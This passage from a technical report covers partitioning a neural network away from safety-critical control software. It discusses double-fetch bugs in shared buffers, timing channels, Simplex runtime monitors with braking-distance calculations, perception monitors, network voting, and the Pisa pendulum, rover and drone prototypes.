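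Rapita Systems' *Safe, portable, non-blocking interprocess communication (part 2)* (2013) describes another method, Simpson's four-slot algorithm, which always gives the reader the most recent valid data without any waiting. The reader has to record which slots it is using in a small region that it can write and the writer can read. In the usual form of a CAB, the reader also marks the buffer it is using. If the brake program does this in memory that Linux can read, Linux can detect when the brake program reads.

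The brake program can use the sequence number in the report to detect a copy that mixes old and new data, without needing an extra path. Linux makes the number odd before it changes the report, and makes it the next even number when it has finished. The brake program reads the number, copies the report and reads the number again. If the number was odd or has changed, the copy may be mixed, so the program discards it and tries again. It should give up after two or three attempts, because an intruder could keep changing the number. This method protects only against accidents, since an intruder can write a misleading mixture and give it a valid number.

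### Copy first, then check

The brake program should handle each report in this order:

1. Copy all 208 bytes into private memory, using the sequence number to detect a mixture.
2. Check the length. The number of obstacles must be between 0 and 16. This check comes before the range check, which uses that number to decide how many entries to examine.
3. Check that every distance, direction and speed is within its permitted range.
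4. Check the sequence number. If it is the same as last time, there is no new report. If it is lower, Linux has probably restarted or gone wrong.
5. Check the age.
6. Use the copy, and do not look at the shared buffer again until the next report.

If any check fails, the brake program treats the report as missing. It should not repair the report, for example by reducing an impossible distance to the permitted maximum, because there is no reason to trust the rest.

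The first step is easy to leave out because checking the report in place seems to save time. The table shows what can happen without that step.

| Step | Linux | Brake program | Number of obstacles in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes a report with 3 obstacles | | 3 |
| 2 | | Reads the number and finds that 3 is within the limit | 3 |
| 3 | Changes the number to 4,000 | | 4,000 |
| 4 | | Reads the number again and copies 4,000 entries into an array with room for 16 | 4,000 |

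The brake program writes 48,000 bytes into a 192-byte space and destroys its own data. The hypervisor cannot prevent this, because the brake program is allowed to write to its own memory. If the brake program copies the report before checking it, Linux can still change the buffer, but the brake program checks and uses the same number.

Reading the same shared value twice is a *double fetch*. *Automated Detection, Exploitation, and Elimination of Double-Fetch Bugs using Modern CPU Features* (2017) defines a double-fetch bug as a double fetch that an attacker can exploit by changing the data between the two reads. In its example, a program measures the length of a string that ends with a zero byte, and then a second thread replaces the zero, making the string longer than the program expects.

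With dedicated cores, Linux runs at the same time as the brake program and can make the change at any moment. Time windows on a single core leave fewer opportunities, but a device that Linux controls could still write to the buffer during the brake program's window.

Even if a program's source code copies data out of shared memory, the compiled program may read the shared memory again instead of using the copy. Compilers can make this change for speed because they are designed to treat memory as unchanged by anything outside the program. Xen Project's *paravirtualized drivers incautious about shared memory contents* (2015) reports that compiler optimisations could cause such double fetches in drivers that serve virtual machines. Beulich's correction to those drivers, *backends* (2015), explains that the security check applied only to the first value fetched, and it forces the compiler to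 read the shared data once. The Xen advisory warns that a bug in some versions of the GCC compiler can defeat this method for certain data structures, although not for those in Xen's own drivers. Engineers should therefore inspect the compiled brake program as well as its source code.

### How old the data can be

Suppose Linux writes a report every 20 milliseconds and a control loop in the critical partition reads the newest one every 20 milliseconds, with nothing to synchronise them. In the worst case, the loop reads just before a new report arrives. The report it gets is already 20 milliseconds old, plus the time that reports take to cross the channel. The loop then acts on that report for another 20 milliseconds, until it reads again. The bound is therefore:

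> greatest age = writer's period + transit time + reader's period

The transit time is usually negligible. In the rover, more than 99% of 64-byte messages crossed to the other partition and back within 10 microseconds. The data is then at most 40 milliseconds old, so a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second may travel up to 0.4 metres before it acts on the data.

This age counts from when Linux writes the report, but the camera took the image earlier. If the network needs 70 milliseconds to turn an image into a report, the data can be 110 milliseconds old, which corresponds to 1.1 metres of movement. If Linux sometimes writes 5 milliseconds late, the designer must add that delay too.

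Shorter periods reduce the age. The critical partition can also reduce it by sending its sensor readings and waiting for the answer within the same cycle, as the rover does. The answer then never waits in the buffer, which removes the writer's period from the sum. However, the critical program spends part of its cycle waiting, and it needs a fallback command in case the time limit expires.

The bound applies only while Linux keeps to its schedule. In the car, the brake program runs every 10 milliseconds and stops the car if no report arrives for 200 milliseconds. Reports are due every 20 milliseconds, so Linux can miss eight in a row without triggering a stop. Before the next report is read, the brake program may be acting on data 190 milliseconds old, and the car may have moved 1.9 metres in that time. The stopping distance must be calculated using the age at which the brake program rejects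 a report, because the data can get almost that old before the program stops the car.

To check a report's age, the brake program has to know when Linux wrote it. A timestamp from a clock that both partitions can read is enough to catch accidental delays, but an intruder can write any timestamp. The brake program therefore uses the echoed number in the report. In each cycle, it puts a new random number in the outgoing buffer and records the time, and Linux copies the latest number into its report. If the report contains a number sent 30 milliseconds ago, Linux cannot have written the report before then. This also identifies reports left in the buffer from before a restart. But an intruder can still attach a new number to old obstacle positions. A recent, well-formed report may also be wrong, and the output monitor has to catch that.

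### Virtual devices and middleware

Some designs connect partitions through virtual devices instead of plain buffers. Each device appears to Linux as a network card or disk. A *front-end* driver in Linux puts requests into shared memory, and a *back-end* driver in another partition or the hypervisor carries them out. Virtio, a widely used standard for such devices, is convenient because Linux already has the drivers and Linux programs can use ordinary files and network connections.

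The back end has much more to check than a program that reads fixed reports, because virtio requests contain the pointers and variable lengths that the obstacle report avoids. A request can be a chain of descriptors, each with a memory address, a length, flags and the position of the next descriptor. The back end must check that every address belongs to the guest's memory, that the lengths make sense and that the chain does not loop back on itself. It must then interpret the request, whose format depends on the device.

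Double fetches can occur in many places, as they did in Xen. Felix Wilhelm found them there during research on the security of virtual devices, which Insinuator's *Xen XSA 155* (2015) describes. The Xen Project corrected drivers that provide virtual disks, network cards, displays and PCI devices on Linux and NetBSD. It also corrected libvchan, a library for simple channels between virtual machines, which could read the positions in its queue more than once. A malicious guest could stop the back end and possibly run its own code there. If the back end ran in the privileged host system instead of a separate partition, the attacker might crash the host or gain its privileges.

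The critical partition should therefore not run a back end for Linux. If Linux needs a disk and a network connection, the designer can give it the hardware directly. If several partitions must share a disk, the back end belongs in a third partition, where a successful attack does not reach the brake program. It is also risky for the brake program to use a virtual disk that Linux provides, because front ends read shared memory too, and Xen's first set of fixes covered only the back ends.

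A virtual network would also enlarge the trusted computing base, because the brake program would need software for network protocols to receive obstacle reports through it.

Middleware can also widen the channel. ROS 2, a common framework for robots, lets programs exchange messages by publishing them under named topics. In the rover, Nesti and colleagues ran a separate copy of ROS 2 in each partition and built a custom connection between them. They needed several attempts to make it work properly with low delay, and they met unexpected behaviour, which they attributed to the complexity of ROS 2's code. The pendulum, which did not use ROS 2, was simpler in this respect.

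A designer who wants middleware for the network can keep it in the untrusted partition. A small program in Linux, called a *bridge*, subscribes to the obstacle topic and converts each message into the 208-byte report. The brake program reads only that report and needs no middleware. If the bridge is faulty or hostile, it can send only what any other program in Linux could send. A bridge that automatically forwards every topic to a second copy of the middleware is much riskier, because every new topic adds to what the critical partition has to interpret.

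### Signals that travel backwards

Memory permissions stop the reader of a one-way buffer from writing to it, but the reader can still send signals back through timing. This matters when the reader holds secret data, like the partition that handles camera images and has no internet access. If that partition receives map updates through a one-way buffer from an online partition, a hostile program inside it could signal to the online partition by choosing whether to read part of the buffer.

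Sison (2026), in the talk *Where are we with Time Protection?* at the September seL4 Summit, explained that just reading the buffer can displace data from the shared cache, and the writer can detect this by timing its next accesses. Page colouring does not prevent this, because both partitions use the same pages and therefore the same part of the cache.

Notifications can also leak information. In seL4, the kernel does different work depending on whether the receiver is already waiting for a signal, and the sender can detect the difference from traces left in the cache. *A Usable System Model for Time Protection* (Sethu, 2025) presents a notification that the kernel delivers only when it switches partitions. The reset that time protection already performs at a switch then erases the traces before the sender runs again. Signals sent before the switch merge into one and wake a single thread,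 because waking a separate thread for each of many signals could delay the switch and reveal something to a third partition.

For shared memory, Sethu gave each partition its own buffer in its own part of the cache. At each switch, trusted code copies the writer's buffer to the reader's, and the copy always takes the same time. This prevents the reader's accesses from affecting the writer's, but it slows the switch. The table gives the time per switch on Cheshire, the RISC-V platform, which ran at only 50 megahertz in these tests.

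| Amount copied | Copy by the kernel | Copy by a trusted program outside the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 ms | 3.2 ms |
| One 4-kilobyte page | 4.3 ms | 4.1 ms |
| 20 pages | 25.3 ms | 15.6 ms |

A faster chip would shorten all these times, but they would still grow with the amount of data. One page is plenty for obstacle reports, but camera images would need far more.

Sethu tested the design with a program in one partition that tried to signal to a program in the other. Over 20,000 samples, the receiving program's measurements showed no sign of a leak beyond what chance could explain, though such a test cannot prove that no leak exists. The tests ran with Cheshire's display controller off, because its constant memory reads carried information between partitions even with page colouring. Sethu also used a temporary workaround for an existing leak in the kernel's scheduler.

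The other software method that Sethu examined reserves cache colours for a shared buffer and reloads the buffer at each switch, so that the cache always starts in the same state. Sison reported that this method uses up colours, of which typical Arm boards have only 16, and still leaks if the buffer is too large, because the cache evicts lines at random.

The seL4 team has therefore turned to Cheshire's hardware-partitioned cache, so that the kernel can flush only the part that holds the shared buffer. In September 2026, the team was still adding the padding for these flushes and had not yet proved either the notifications or the shared memory free of timing channels.

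These methods work only if partitions take turns on a core. If Linux and the brake program run at the same time on dedicated cores, the kernel never switches between them, so it has no point at which to copy the data and reset the cache. A designer with secrets to protect should then assume that a one-way buffer can carry information in both directions.

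## Checking outputs that isolation cannot vouch for

The brake program can copy an obstacle report safely, check its format and confirm that Linux wrote it recently, and still have no evidence that the road is empty. A better hypervisor would not supply that evidence, because isolation limits what passes between partitions outside the declared channels. The designer wants the report to reach the brake program and has declared a channel for it, so no isolation property ensures that the report describes the road correctly.

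Suppose a short program that always reports an empty road replaced the network. The program stays inside its own memory, uses hardly any bandwidth and sends a well-formed report every 20 milliseconds. It has every isolation property the network had and gives the same result on every isolation test, so the tests can't show whether the reports come from a good network or a useless one.

The brake program's format and range checks constrain the reports only by bounding their values. A range check rejects a reported distance of 300 metres but accepts one of 80 metres when the obstacle is actually at 20. A bound is enough if every permitted value is harmless in every situation. For example, a network that sets the cabin temperature between 18 and 24 degrees can be wrong without hurting anyone. No fixed range works for braking, because releasing the brakes is right on an empty road and disastrous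 in front of a wall. The limit has to change with the situation, so the critical partition needs its own measurements of it.

Even then, a safe output may be the wrong one. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier filters for driving software mainly check for collisions, leaving the road and manoeuvres the vehicle can't perform. They do not check whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints or avoid restricted areas, so they would accept a car driving safely to the wrong destination.

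### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is a common way to make the limit depend on the situation. It combines a learned controller with the output monitor and fallback controller in the critical partition. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces the architecture to Lui Sha's work on control systems. Nesti and colleagues explain that engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers safely and to update controllers while a machine was running.

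The fallback controller can do much less than the learned one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. In the car, the learned controller has to drive through a town, but the fallback controller may only have to stop the car, so it can be small enough for engineers to verify.

A state is *recoverable* if the fallback controller could take over in that state and keep the machine safe from then on. The state includes the machine's position and speed and the positions of nearby obstacles. In each cycle, the critical partition does the following:

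1. It reads the learned controller's command.
2. The output monitor predicts the state at the end of the cycle if the machine carries out that command.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, the monitor passes the command to the actuators.
4. If it is not, the monitor discards the command and the fallback controller takes over.

The monitor has to check that the next state is recoverable, not just the present one, because the command changes the state before the monitor can act again. If the machine starts in a recoverable state and the monitor always makes this check, the machine stays safe, because either the command leads to another recoverable state or the fallback controller takes over while the machine is still recoverable.

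This reasoning depends on the critical partition and assumes nothing about the learned controller, which may be badly trained or under an intruder's control. Bansal and colleagues assume that the monitor never approves an unsafe action, that the fallback controller always has a safe action available, and that the machine starts in a state where such an action exists. They also assume that the sensors work, since a monitor with the wrong distance to an obstacle will make the wrong prediction.

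The monitor needs a stricter rule for returning control than for taking it away. If it returned control as soon as the learned controller's command passed the check, the two controllers might alternate many times a second. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns control only once the robot is back in a smaller region near its intended path.

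### Braking from 10 metres per second

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and the output monitor makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Once the brakes are on, the car needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. It also travels 1 metre before the monitor's next decision, so it needs 11 metres in all.

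This figure assumes that the car holds its speed during the cycle. If the learned controller may accelerate, the distance is:

> distance needed = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

Here v is the present speed, T is the cycle time, a is the acceleration during the cycle and b is the braking deceleration. If the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it covers 1.015 metres during the cycle and ends at 10.3 metres per second. It then needs 10.609 metres to stop, for a total of 11.6 metres.

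A monitor that calculates its threshold from the present speed alone therefore sets it 0.6 metres too low. If the obstacle is 11.3 metres away, the monitor allows the acceleration because 11.3 is more than 11.0. At the next decision, the obstacle is 10.285 metres away and the car needs 10.609 metres to stop. The fallback controller brakes at once, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 1.8 metres per second.

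The designer can require 11.6 metres at all times or calculate the distance from the acceleration in each command. The second option interferes less, because a command to hold the present speed needs only 11.0 metres. With a 10-millisecond cycle like the brake program's, the two distances differ by only 6 centimetres. Other delays may then matter more. For example, if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to start working, the car needs about 2 metres more.

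Practical systems sometimes leave out the prediction. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum monitor checks only whether the present state is inside the recoverable region. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead, but they omitted this because they had little computing time and considered their estimate of the region cautious enough.

### When the prediction leaves something out

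Jäger and colleagues tested a monitor that predicts one step ahead but uses a simplified model of the machine. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path. The monitor ran every 0.05 seconds and could choose between two fallback controllers, one that could recover from more states and one that drove faster. To imitate a fault, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering.

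In the first simulation, the robot's motion followed exactly the equations the monitor used, and a one-step prediction was enough. In four sets of 1,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path.

The second simulation added wheel slip and sensor noise, and the third test used the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation in tests on circular paths. Predicting further ahead means holding the same command for longer in the prediction, so the monitor switches to a fallback controller sooner.

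| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Simulation with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds (one step) | 3.3 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |

On the real robot, even the best one-step configuration allowed a deviation of 5.4 metres. Only the 0.75-second prediction kept the robot within 1 metre in every test. This margin came from trial and error, with 5 to 10 faults per setting, so it is not proven for other surfaces or speeds. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip, actuator delays and acceleration limits to the model so that a proof can cover them.

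They also let a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver drive a real urban route. With a 0.6-second prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path in all three runs. A fallback controller took over once per run on average, for about a second at most, not counting switches at the start and end of the route.

### Monitors that check the machine's state

The simplest monitor is a *safety envelope*, a set of limits on measured quantities such as speed and distance. Nesti and colleagues use one for their rover because equations that cover every danger are difficult to write. An envelope takes little computing time, but its limits must be set for the worst case, so it often intervenes when there is no danger.

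*Reachability analysis* is more precise. The monitor calculates every state that the machine could reach within a certain time and rejects the command if any of them is dangerous. These states soon form a curved, irregular set, so the monitor encloses them in a simpler shape, such as a box. The box contains some states that the machine can't reach, and the next step of the calculation starts from the whole box, so the excess grows with each step and the monitor ends up rejecting safe commands. Tighter shapes reduce the excess but take longer to calculate, perhaps longer than a control cycle.

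Jäger and colleagues avoid this delay by doing the reachability analysis in advance, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of a fallback controller. The robot's monitor then only has to look up whether the predicted state is in the resulting region. It also accounts for how sharply the path ahead bends, because a controller can recover from more states on a gentle bend than on a sharp one. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, out of a 50-millisecond cycle. The researchers have not yet explained the large gap between these times, and a designer would need a proven upper bound on decision time before relying on the monitor.

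A *safety filter* changes a dangerous command as little as possible instead of handing over control. With the obstacle at 11.3 metres, a filter could reduce the car's acceleration from 3 to about 1.4 metres per second squared, and the car could still stop in time. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. For some machines, the problem takes an unpredictable time to solve or has no solution, so the critical partition still needs a fallback command. Near the limit, small changes in the measurements can also switch the filter on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators.

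Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands and gradually give the fallback controller more weight as the system gets closer to danger. This gives smoother control, but a mixture of two safe commands may be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the average command drives the car into the post.

### Checking whether the road is really empty

All these monitors need the positions of obstacles. If a monitor takes them from the network's reports, it will approve full acceleration towards a pedestrian the network has missed, so the monitor needs a separate source of information.

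Bansal and colleagues use a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and a conventional algorithm that groups nearby points into objects without identifying them. Members of the group had earlier proved that the algorithm detects a stationary object at distance x if the object's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. The minimum height for guaranteed detection therefore increases with distance. This relation gives the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

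In simulation, the researchers recorded a driving network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle in the way, which has the same effect as a missed detection. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs with the network alone and stopped in time in all ten when the lidar check was added.

When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the network alone completed every run in about 10.5 seconds. The basic lidar check had no information about lanes and often stopped the car needlessly, so the car completed only one run in ten. A second version took the lane positions from the network and merely released the accelerator for obstacles in other lanes. With this version, the car completed seven runs in ten, taking about 15 seconds for each.

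The second version is unsuitable if an intruder might control Linux. The intruder could hide an obstacle and move the reported lane boundaries, so that the lidar check would place the obstacle in another lane and not brake. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee covers only failures of obstacle detection that occur while lane detection works. Even without an intruder, this is a strong assumption in their test system, because one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data.

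A safer way to reduce needless stops is to have the critical partition report the obstacle to the planner in Linux. The planner can then propose another path, which the monitor checks like any other. In a separate simulation, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way, and the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop.

### Monitoring the network itself

If no independent sensor can cover the scene, the designer can look for signs that the network is likely to be wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compare three kinds of monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

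- An *operating-domain monitor* checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range for which engineers designed the system.
- An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether the image resembles the training images, for example in brightness and colour saturation.
- A *model-scope monitor* checks whether the network's internal values resemble those that accompanied correct detections.

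An operating-domain monitor can run in the critical partition if that partition has the position sensors. Engineers can also verify the monitor, because it applies explicit rules. But the network can still be wrong within its intended conditions.

Out-of-distribution monitors have a similar weakness. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, and an image that an attacker has altered slightly may look ordinary to the monitor. Counting the unusual images a monitor catches does not show whether it makes the aircraft safer, so Dario and colleagues judge monitors by the wrong outputs they reject, the wrong outputs they accept and the right outputs they reject.

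*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured this weakness on 2,693 photographs. Its object detector found 64.3% of the people in them. Three out-of-distribution monitors barely helped, because the photographs resembled the training images. The detector found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the photographs those monitors accepted.

Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict when the detector would miss someone, which it does by comparing the detector's internal values with a second network's description of the same image. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted and missed the other 15.5% without a warning from the monitor. On unfamiliar kinds of image, including drawings, paintings and bad-weather scenes, the detector found on average only 34.2% of people with the monitor,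 compared with 29.1% without one.

A network's confidence scores are not a reliable warning either. The network assigns them only to candidate objects, and *TRIM* (2026) points out that a missed object may not be among the candidates.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports better results for a monitor that checks a perception network against a written specification. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary driving scenarios. But with only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be as low as 79%. The paper attributes at least one of the two misses to a gap in the specification, so in that case the monitor worked as designed but let a wrong output through.

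Monitors that read a network's internal values are also hard to place safely. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor runs two large networks on each image, so it would normally run in Linux, next to the detector. An intruder who controls Linux could make it approve everything. The critical partition can still slow down when the monitor raises an alarm, but the absence of an alarm should never override the partition's own checks.

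### Voting among networks

How much the voting in Biondi and colleagues' design helps depends on how often the networks make the same mistake.

Suppose three networks each give a wrong answer 1% of the time about whether a pedestrian is ahead. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

> 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

If a fifth of each network's errors are common to all three, perhaps because low sun has dazzled the camera, all three networks are wrong together 0.2% of the time. Their separate errors, at 0.8% each, add about 0.02%, so the majority is wrong about 0.22% of the time. This is still lower than one network's error rate, but about seven times the rate calculated for independent errors.

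Adding more networks reduces only the 0.02%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of meeting a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In the example, that chance is 0.2%, the share of cases that mislead every network.

The designer can also change the voting rule. If the car brakes whenever any of the three networks detects a pedestrian, it misses a pedestrian only when all three do. With independent errors, this happens 0.0001% of the time. With the shared errors, it still happens 0.2% of the time. The car also brakes needlessly more often under this rule.

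Shared errors are common in practice. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately could fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

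Voting can still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) studied 48 versions of a program and found that their failures were not independent, but groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single versions. These results are for programs and language models, so a designer would have to measure which errors the actual perception networks share.

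*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers a useful measure: the improvement voting actually delivers, as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent. In the pedestrian example, this share is about 80%. The remaining failures account for the seven-fold difference, so a safety case should also state the failure rate itself.

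Using different network designs or training data may reduce shared errors, but *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) notes that this diversity does not prevent a common failure when every voter receives the same faulty evidence. Three networks that share one dirty camera may all miss the same pedestrian. A second camera helps when the first is dirty, and a radar also helps when the sun is low.

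### Is a good monitor as hard to build as the network?

One objection to output monitors is that they have to solve the same problem as the network. A monitor can tell that a report of an empty road is wrong only if it can detect the pedestrian itself. If engineers could build a small, verified program that detected pedestrians reliably, they could use it instead of the network.

Biondi and colleagues suggest a small network as the monitor because checking a command may be much easier than computing one, which also answers this objection. In path planning, for example, a planner may have to compare thousands of routes for safety, comfort and travel time. The monitor only has to check that one proposed path stays far enough from every measured obstacle and that the car can stop along it.

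This answer works for commands and plans, because the monitor can compare them with measured distances and speeds. It works much less well for perception, because the monitor would have to determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, which is the network's own task. Zimmermann and colleagues needed a second large network to predict the first one's mistakes.

A designer can sometimes avoid this problem by giving the monitor an easier task. Bansal and colleagues' lidar algorithm can't distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but the car should stop for either. This approach causes some needless stops, and the designer has to decide how many are acceptable, because the network's abilities are of little value if the monitor stops the car so often that nobody wants to use it.

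### When checking fails

The most serious gap arises when only the network can detect a danger. Suppose a pedestrian is in the camera's view but outside the radar's, and the network classifies the road as empty. The brake program can compare this output with the car's speed and the radar readings, but both are consistent with an empty road, so no comparison rule can reveal the pedestrian. The designer has to give the critical partition a sensor that covers the area, or keep the car away from places where pedestrians may be present.

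A medical diagnosis can be even harder to check. Suppose a network examines a chest X-ray and reports no pneumonia in a patient who has it. That is a permitted answer and is true of many patients, and there is no physical quantity, such as a stopping distance, to compare it with. A second network may make the same mistake. A doctor's examination or a laboratory test can provide independent evidence, but if the system requests one only when the network seems uncertain, it will miss errors the network reports with high confidence.

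Sometimes the monitor detects the danger but the fallback controller has no safe action left. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 8 metres in front of the car and stands still. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 11 metres to stop. The learned controller's last command may have been safe for every obstacle the sensors could detect at the time. The monitor should have limited the speed earlier, because the van could have been hiding someone. To stop within 8 metres, with the same brakes and cycle time, the car must travel no faster than about 8.4 metres per second, or 30 kilometres an hour, and must not accelerate.

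Stopping may itself be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. The fallback controller therefore has to get the car to the hard shoulder or the aircraft to a runway, which requires more sensors and more code in the critical partition.

Dividing the software into a learned controller, a monitor and a fallback controller does not make a machine safe by itself. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what engineers still have to show: that the monitor detects hazards early enough, that the fallback controller can keep the system safe, and that shared sensors, power supplies or processors can't cause both to fail. If they can't show this for some situation, such as fog that blinds both a car's camera and its lidar, the monitor must detect the situation in time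 to stop the car, or the operator must not let the car drive where it could occur.

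## Three working systems: a pendulum, a rover and a drone

Researchers at the Sant'Anna school in Pisa have built three machines in which a neural network shares a chip with the software that keeps the machine safe. Nesti and colleagues described a pendulum and a rover in a 2025 preprint and a 2026 journal article. *Supporting AI-powered real-time cyber-physical systems on heterogeneous platforms via hypervisor technology* (Cittadini, Marinoni and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone that follows moving targets. The tests on these machines give useful evidence about output monitors and timing but little about isolation, because none of them included an attempt to break through the hypervisor.

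| | Pendulum | Rover | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical partition | Erika, one core | Linux and ROS 2, two cores | FreeRTOS, one core |
| Untrusted partition | Linux, three cores | Linux, two cores | Linux, three cores and an accelerator |
| Network's task | Keep a pole upright | Drive along a corridor | Detect objects to follow |
| Sensors in the critical partition | Two angle encoders | Lidar | Motion sensor and two lidars |
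| Control period | 4 ms | 100 ms | 4 ms |
| Fallback | Simple linear controller | Speed limits and a stop | Hovering |
| Main test | A push | A thrown box and doubled speed commands | A fault in Linux |

### The CLARE hypervisor

All three machines use CLARE, a type 1 hypervisor from Accelerat, a company spun off from the school. Engineers assign cores, memory and devices to partitions before the machine starts. Altera's product page *CLARE* lists two more components. One is middleware that runs on each partition's operating system and passes messages between partitions. The other is a toolkit that generates the configuration and checks it against design rules.

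Besides dividing the cache and reserving memory bandwidth, CLARE randomises where code sits in memory and checks that programs follow permitted sequences of instructions. Slides by Accelerat (2022) also propose giving partitions separate memory banks. Neither set of experiments measures how well any of these protections work.

Three of the seven researchers who worked on the pendulum and rover declare shares in Accelerat. Two of them also sit on its board, and the third is an employee. One of the drone's designers is Accelerat's chief executive. Their claims that CLARE provides strong isolation between partitions therefore need independent tests, though these ties are no reason to doubt their timings.

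### How the pendulum works

A motor turns a horizontal arm, and a pole swings freely from the arm's end. The controller must balance the pole upright by moving the arm. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional controller can do this well, but they chose the pendulum because it moves fast enough to test the design's timing.

The chip has four main processor cores and an area of *programmable logic*, circuits that the designer can configure. Linux runs on three cores with 2 gigabytes of memory, and Erika, the small real-time operating system used in the Apollo prototype, runs on one core with 256 megabytes. A circuit in the programmable logic samples the two angle encoders 16,000 times a second. Only Erika can access the encoders and the motor.

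The two partitions work together as follows:

1. Every 4 milliseconds, a control task on Erika reads the angles, works out the pendulum's state and sends it to Linux.
2. A Linux program runs the network on that state and sends back a motor command.
3. The control task reads the network's command and also calculates the fallback controller's command.
4. Every 2 milliseconds, the output monitor checks the state and whether Linux has sent a fresh command. The control task then drives the motor with the command from whichever controller the monitor has selected.

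The fallback controller multiplies each of the four numbers that describe the pendulum's error by a fixed gain and adds the results. The network is small, with 128 neurons in its hidden layer and 769 parameters. The researchers trained it in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm, which kept the better half of 50 candidates in each of 250 generations. They gave the simulated pole random pushes so that the network would learn to withstand them.

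### The recoverable ellipsoid

The monitor must identify the states from which the fallback controller could still stop the pole from falling. The state x consists of four numbers: the angles of the arm and the pole, and the speeds at which those angles are changing. All four are zero when the pole is upright and still.

No formula gives the exact set of recoverable states, because the pendulum's equations of motion are nonlinear. Nesti and colleagues therefore approximate it from inside with an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an oval in four dimensions:

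> R = {x : xᵀPx < 1}

P is a 4×4 matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. It is symmetric and positive definite, so xᵀPx is greater than zero for every state except the upright one. An optimisation program chooses P to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The researchers call xᵀPx an instability index, which is 0 at the upright position and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what P does. If we ignore the arm, the state is just the pole's angle θ, in radians, and its speed ω, in radians per second. Let the rows of P be (25, 5) and (5, 4). The index is then:

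> xᵀPx = 25θ² + 10θω + 4ω²

If the pole leans by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, and is falling further at 0.3 radians per second, the index is 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.91. If it leans by the same angle but is moving back towards upright at the same speed, the index is 0.25 − 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.31. A limit on the angle alone would treat these two states as equally dangerous.

When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the fallback controller. It returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1, a threshold chosen by experiment. In the published test, after a strong push, the network drove the pole towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the pole, and then returned control to the network.

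To check the ellipsoid, the researchers sampled states on its boundary and simulated the fallback controller from each one. They repeated this while varying the model's physical parameters by 5%, and the controller recovered from every state they tried. This is good evidence that the ellipsoid is cautious, but they point out that sampling can't guarantee it. The real pendulum may also behave in ways the model leaves out.

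A more serious weakness is that the monitor does not predict the system's state one step ahead, which a guarantee of stability requires. In the simplified example, the monitor would leave the network in control at an index of 0.91. If a wrong command then added 0.06 radians per second to the pole's speed, the index would rise to about 1.1 before the monitor could intervene. The control task updates the motor only every 4 milliseconds, so the wrong command would also stay in force for that long.

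The fallback controller might still recover, since the true recoverable region is larger than the ellipsoid, and the researchers never saw it fail. A designer could get a guarantee without a prediction by switching at a lower index, chosen so that no single command can carry the state out of the ellipsoid. The fallback controller would then take over from the network more often.

### Timings on the pendulum

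The researchers measured each step 10,000 times.

| Step | Shortest (µs) | Longest (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the encoders | 0.79 | 2.39 |
| Read the network's command | 1.69 | 3.18 |
| Calculate the instability index | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Select a controller | 0.11 | 3.12 |
| Send the state to Linux | 1.70 | 3.69 |
| Complete exchange with the network | 289 | 3,976 |

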